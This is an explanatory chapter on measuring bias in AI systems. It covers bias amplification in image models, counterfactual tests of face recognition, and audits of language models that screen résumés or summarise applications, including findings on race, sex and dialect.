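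*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), by Melissa Hall and colleagues, looked for the causes of amplification by adding artificial associations to simple image data. How much amplification occurred varied with the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to predict. This fits the kitchen example with the roles reversed, since a model relies on whichever clue is easier to recognise.

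For image generators, some apparent amplification comes from a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. Captions often mention a person's sex, especially when it is unusual for the occupation, while a test prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" does not. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared generated pictures with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts more closely, and much of the amplification disappeared. Developers still have to deal with the difference because users write short prompts too, but changing the learning method alone would not remove it.

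### Why individual tests are difficult

Most of these harms appear only across many cases. A single generated picture of a male engineer treats nobody unfairly, but if 95 of 100 pictures of engineers show men, the set gives a distorted impression of who does the job. A false match harms one identifiable person, but only false-match rates across many people can show whether race played a part.

A test for individual discrimination would need counterfactual pairs of pictures. To test CLIP, an analyst could take a photograph of a male doctor, change only his apparent sex, and check whether CLIP now scores "nurse" higher than "doctor". This is harder than changing one entry on an application form, because the analyst has to alter the face, hair and perhaps clothing while keeping the age, expression, lighting and background the same. Image-editing models can do this, but they have learned associations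 of their own. If the editing model also makes the woman younger or gives her a friendlier expression, the analyst can't tell which change affected the result.

CausalFaces, one of the image sets that Girrbach and colleagues used to test CLIP, consists of computer-generated faces, which let researchers vary apparent race and sex separately from features such as pose and lighting. Results on artificial faces may not carry over to photographs, though, and people still have to judge whether two faces differ only in the intended way.

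Face recognition is harder still to test this way, because a false match involves two people. An analyst would have to start with photographs of two white women, change the apparent race of both, and check whether the similarity score rises. The test is fair only if the altered faces are as different as the originals were. Checking this requires a measure of facial similarity that works equally well for every race, which the recognition program may lack. Human judges are not an obvious substitute, since people also find it harder to tell apart faces from groups they seldom see.

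## Language models screening résumés: from web text to hiring decisions

Image models trained on captioned pictures learn which words usually accompany pictures of women or men. Language models learn similar associations from text alone, and employers now use these models to summarise résumés, rank applicants and recommend whom to interview. Researchers study how these associations pass from web text into hiring decisions by examining what a model learns at each stage of training, or by giving a finished model the same résumé under different names.

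### When stereotypes appear in training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Shorter post-training stages then teach it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers its developer wants. Most companies publish only the finished model, but a few research groups also release checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from the open models OLMo 2 and Pythia.

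The bias tests used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence states a stereotype, such as that old people can't learn new tricks, and the other reverses it, here by saying the same of young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means that neither kind of sentence gets the higher probability more often.

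In the version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the score rose most steeply within the first 6.82% of pre-training. Much of the rise came even earlier. In a separate run with more early checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score went from 46% in the untrained model to 58% after about 1% of the training steps, while the model became much better at predicting ordinary text. The overall scores changed little later in pre-training and throughout post-training.

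The untrained model's results also show that a model that has learned no stereotypes does not necessarily score 50%. It preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender and 21% of the pairs about religion, presumably because of incidental features of the sentences, such as word length. The change in a score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

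To find out whether the preferences follow the training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often pairs of words appear within 40 words of each other in samples of it. They compared this with what chance would produce, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u and v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Suppose the name of a nationality appears in 1% of passages and "lazy" in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of passages. If they appear together in 0.08%, their PMI is log₂(0.08/0.02) = 2. If "diligent" is as common as "lazy" but appears with the nationality in only 0.01% of passages, its PMI is log₂(0.01/0.02) = −1. The nationality is then more strongly associated with the stereotyped word, by a PMI difference of 3.

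The more the text favoured a stereotyped wording, the more the models tended to prefer it, even after adjustments for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in the untrained models but significant from step 2,000 onwards, in both model families and on both tests. It suggests that models learn stereotypes along with other patterns of word use. However, Yahia and colleagues did not retrain a model on text with altered word patterns, so they can't say how much its preferences would change.

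### How much depends on chance and on the choice of text

Ten versions of a Pythia model differ only in their random seed, a number that controls the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. Their final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points, but that category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs.

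Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text, called data recipes. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%, so no recipe brought either score down to 50%. Leaving out Reddit text moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

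Many of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison used one seed per recipe, and among the smaller Pythia models, changing only the seed moved the CrowS-Pairs score by up to 3.9 points. Each score also has a margin of error of about 2.4 points because the test contains a limited number of sentences. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that deleting a source such as Reddit would reliably reduce racial stereotypes. Since the two tests give conflicting results on race, a developer could describe the same deletion as an improvement or a setback.

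### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues compared small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 before and after post-training. This time they measured how much more probable the stereotyped sentences were, on a logarithmic scale. Post-training strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and weakened it by 9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three.

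They also looked for the places inside each model that produce these preferences. First they added random noise to the model's representation of the word that names the group, which weakened the preference. Then they restored the original values at one place at a time and measured how much of the preference came back:

recovery = (restored preference − disrupted preference) / (original preference − disrupted preference)

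If the preference falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then returns to 0.08, the recovery is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, so the restored place accounts for most of the effect. The most important places were nearly the same before and after post-training. Values copied from a model before post-training worked almost as well in its post-trained version as that version's own values. In these models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, post-training seems to leave the learned associations largely intact.

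### Résumé audits of employers and of models

Economists measure discrimination in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively Black names received callbacks about 6.5% of the time, and those with distinctively white names about 9.7%, or 50% more often.

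Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in 2022, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the racial gap in that study as 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites 1.6 points, the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

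Gao and colleagues copied this design but had language models make the decisions. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white first and last name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers gave each of 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to invite that person to a phone interview.

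The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from May 2023, approved résumés with white-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The other two favoured Black-coded names by about 0.4 points, but with so many models under test, gaps that small could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

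Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's racial gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points they cite for human employers. But GPT-3.5 approved about 91% of all candidates, while the employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one in ten. In relative terms, GPT-3.5 approved white-coded names only about 2% more often than Black-coded names, but it refused Black-coded names about a quarter more often. The gap would therefore matter more than the approval rates suggest if an employer used the model to discard the weakest applications.

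### A small gap can hide many unequal decisions

Each pair of candidates is a counterfactual pair, so the same data can serve as an individual test. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap between the groups:

discrimination score = (pairs where only the Black-coded name succeeds − pairs where only the white-coded name succeeds) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It approved only the white-coded name in 953 of them and only the Black-coded name in 443, so its score is (443 − 953) / 24,024, or −2.12 percentage points. The table compares it with four other models.

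| Model | Approval rate | Only the white-coded name approved | Only the Black-coded name approved | Discrimination score, in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 953 | 443 | −2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | +3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | +0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | +0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | +0.67 | 2.3% |

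GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap between the groups, yet it treated the two candidates differently in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5. Because it approved only about 13% of candidates, that many differing pairs meant a candidate approved under one name had roughly a 45% chance of refusal under the other.

The two kinds of test can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.4-mini does better than Gemma-4-31B on a group test because only Gemma-4-31B has a statistically significant gap, but it does worse on an individual test because it gave different answers in more than three times as many pairs.

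Gao and colleagues judged significance with McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of unequal pair:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs in which only one of the two names succeeds. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5 scores 186 and GPT-oss-120b scores 0.5. The test measures whether the unequal decisions favor one group of names, so a model could treat the two names differently in every pair and still pass if it favored each group half the time.

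### Which unequal decisions are due to race

A model may give different answers to the two résumés in a pair for reasons other than race. Changing a name also changes its length, its spelling and how often it appeared in the training text, and any of these may change the answer when the model is near its threshold. An analyst can check for these effects by also comparing two white-coded names with each other, and two Black-coded names with each other.

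Suppose a model gives different answers in 12% of pairs with one white-coded and one Black-coded name. If pairs of names from the same group also get different answers 12% of the time, the model is unreliable, but there is no sign that race adds to the problem. If same-group pairs get different answers only 2% of the time, most of the 12% depends on the racial signal.

The audit of 14 models has no same-group pairs, so it is uncertain how many decisions depended on race. Among its 1,396 unequal pairs, GPT-3.5 favored one group in about 510 more pairs than the other. If its arbitrary reactions to names were equally likely to help either group, at least that many pairs reflect race. For GPT-oss-120b, the number could be anywhere from almost none to 2,803.

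Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, did include same-group pairs. They tested four embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job posting into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how similar the two lists are. They measured how often a résumé among the top n fell out of the top n after a small change:

exclusion = number of top-n résumés that rank below n after the change / n

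Changing the apparent race or sex of the name pushed about 46% of résumés out of the top five. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a very similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces caused one model to exclude 73% of the top five. Much of the apparent discrimination was therefore a general sensitivity to trivial changes.

But some of it depended on the group. The same model excluded 63% of the top five when a woman's name replaced a man's, but only 28% when a man's name replaced a woman's. If only the change of name had mattered, the two figures should have been about equal.

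Language models can also affect an application by summarising it for someone else. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) produced nearly one million summaries of synthetic résumés, using names that signalled eight combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary listed the applicant's experience, and a fourth explained how well that experience suited the job. The factual sentences changed little with the name. The wording of the fourth varied more, and in a few cases it varied greatly. In one example, the summaries described the same person as having either "the ability to direct staff" or experience of "staff management".

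Two of the four models that had written the summaries then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When given the original résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When given only the fourth sentence of each summary, they showed negligible group differences, but their scores for the same candidate varied more from name to name. Nghiem and colleagues measured this variation by counting how many of a candidate's eight versions, each under a different name, reached a cut-off score. If six versions pass and two fail, 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 possible pairs of names get different decisions. With a cut-off of 6, one model's decisions differed for 2.9% of pairs when it scored the résumés and 10.2% when it scored only the fourth sentence.

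They call this pattern "symmetric instability". It counts as individual discrimination, but a candidate of any race may lose, as with the bank officer who decides loans by tossing a coin. Race did play some part, since two names from different racial groups were usually more likely than two from the same group to produce a large difference in wording.

In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name did too. An employer could therefore run its model twice on every résumé and have a person review those with unusually large differences, without recording anyone's race. The reviewer might not correct the model, however. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a racially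 biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Did post-training reverse the racial gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains why later models stopped favouring white-coded names. On this account, GPT-3.5 reproduced a pattern in its pre-training text, developers then trained their models to avoid it, and some models ended up favouring Black-coded names. This explanation seems to contradict Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training changes stereotypes very little.

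Both results could be right, because one study compares the probabilities of two sentences and the other records answers to a hiring question. Post-training could change whom a model recommends for interview without removing the model's association between a group and a trait. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise finds that the social status a model associates with a surname does not reliably predict whether the model will favour that surname in a later decision.

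The studies also used different models. The comparison of models before and after post-training tested small open models, while the résumé audit tested mostly larger ones, many of them commercial. Only one model in the audit dates from 2023, so it is the only evidence there that models of that period favoured white applicants. Its successors differ from it in size and pre-training text as well as post-training. Size may matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the audit and the larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant one.

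Researchers could directly test the role of post-training in the reversal by running the résumé audit on one open model before and after post-training. Models without post-training often fail to give a usable answer, but researchers could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Until someone does this, that role remains a hypothesis.

### Dialect as a signal of race

Older evidence suggests that post-training can change how a model responds to an open mention of race without changing other reactions. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King tested language models on text in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models were fairly positive about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but judged people negatively when only the dialect signalled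 their race. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which their developers had trained with human feedback. Keita and colleagues note that the models also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect.

Newer models still show this prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compares how 19 models from nine organisations rate texts in African American English and standard American English. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. All 19 also rated these writers as less educated and their tone as less professional. In the résumé audit, by contrast, most later models favoured Black-coded names or showed no gap. A model that shows no bias against Black-coded names may therefore still be biased against African American English.

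The prejudice may come from several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes filters that remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pre-training text, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Post-training may add to the problem, because the reward models that developers often use to score a language model's answers tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect and might also learn to judge its speakers less favorably.

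The measured bias also depends on how a tester prompts the model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds a bias against tweets in African American English both when a model rates them alone and when it compares them with standard English. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias stronger. This is consistent with the 2024 result, in which prompts named the racial group, because a model may have learned to avoid negative statements about a group while remaining biased against its dialect.

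A tester can create counterfactual pairs by writing the same content in two dialects, but whether a difference in their ratings is discrimination depends on the job. An employer hiring a copy editor could treat command of standard English as an explanatory attribute. For a warehouse job, the dialect of an applicant's messages has little bearing on the work and is mainly a proxy attribute for race.

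### How the design of an audit changes its result

Two audits of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini seem to conflict on which sex it favours. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it approved women for interviews 1.85 percentage points more often than men. Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions with the same work history, education and skills. Its estimates averaged $899 a year more for the men's versions. All five models in the salary study gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 3%.

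Part of the salary gap came from wording that Keita and colleagues had added to the résumés. A man's version might describe a "technical lead" and a woman's a "people manager". In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, they gave men and women the same descriptions, so only names, titles such as "Mr." and pronouns differed. When told to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of the four models tested still gave higher estimates for résumés with men's details. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A model may therefore select more women for interview and still suggest paying them less, so an employer that checks only one of these decisions could miss discrimination in the other.

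In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that the direction of models' bias also depended on the format of the question. Models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate applications, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four applications at a time.

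The reversal did not appear in this audit. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black-coded names did 0.2 percentage points worse than white-coded ones, a difference within the margin of error. Both audits included Qwen3.5-397B. It favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' larger study but showed no clear preference in this one, which used different résumés and prompts.

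To check that their method could detect discrimination, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They recovered a gap of half a position almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of a tenth of a position or less from zero. Their results make large gaps in these models unlikely but do not rule out small ones. They also compared only group averages, which could hide unequal decisions about individuals.

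Listing an application first raised it by 0.11 positions in the rankings. This effect was larger than any difference between the groups signaled by names, though chance could explain why it was larger. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) similarly found that four models showed little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames that signal caste, but that the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose.

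Models can also recognise an audit. When four applications differed only in a hobby, a neighbourhood or a name that signalled race, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what these rankings were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. An employer learns little from such a test, because real applicants never submit identical résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed applications of different quality and varied the names across many rankings. The models then mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time.

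Even a careful audit can produce a false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-coded names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-coded ones on a five-point scale. They then found that their schedule had paired Black-coded names with weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared scores for the same applications, the new wording had almost no effect.

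Realistic prompts may reveal gaps that short ones do not. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that using different signals of the same racial group changes both the size and the direction of the measured gap. Because results from another setting may not apply, employers have to test the model with their own prompts, job postings and kinds of decision.

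### The wording of job advertisements

Most audits change the applicant and keep the job the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also changed the wording of the job advertisement. They stated the candidate's sex or race directly and asked six small open models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to that candidate.

In the test of sex, some advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and others used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". On average, women were rated higher than men for the collaborative advertisements (7.53 versus 7.11) but slightly lower for the competitive ones (6.72 versus 6.85). The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, but women's ratings were still lower for the competitive set when the models saw only the descriptions.

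For race, each job had one advertisement that welcomed under-represented candidates and another that asked for "cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the "cultural fit" wording penalises candidates who are not white. Those candidates' ratings did fall further than white candidates' ratings, but white candidates still had the lowest average under both wordings. The "cultural fit" wording reduced Black candidates' advantage over white candidates from 1.29 points to 0.09. This counts as a penalty if the analyst compares the same candidate across the two advertisements, but not if the analyst compares different candidates for the same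 advertisement.

The models were rating how well a job suited a person, so they may have predicted that Black candidates would feel less welcome at such a company. Even an accurate prediction could do harm, because many job sites choose which vacancies to show each user. A site that relied on these ratings would show the "cultural fit" jobs to fewer Black users than the inclusive ones. Users who never saw a vacancy would not appear in the employer's records, just as borrowers whom a lender discourages from applying do not appear in the lender's.
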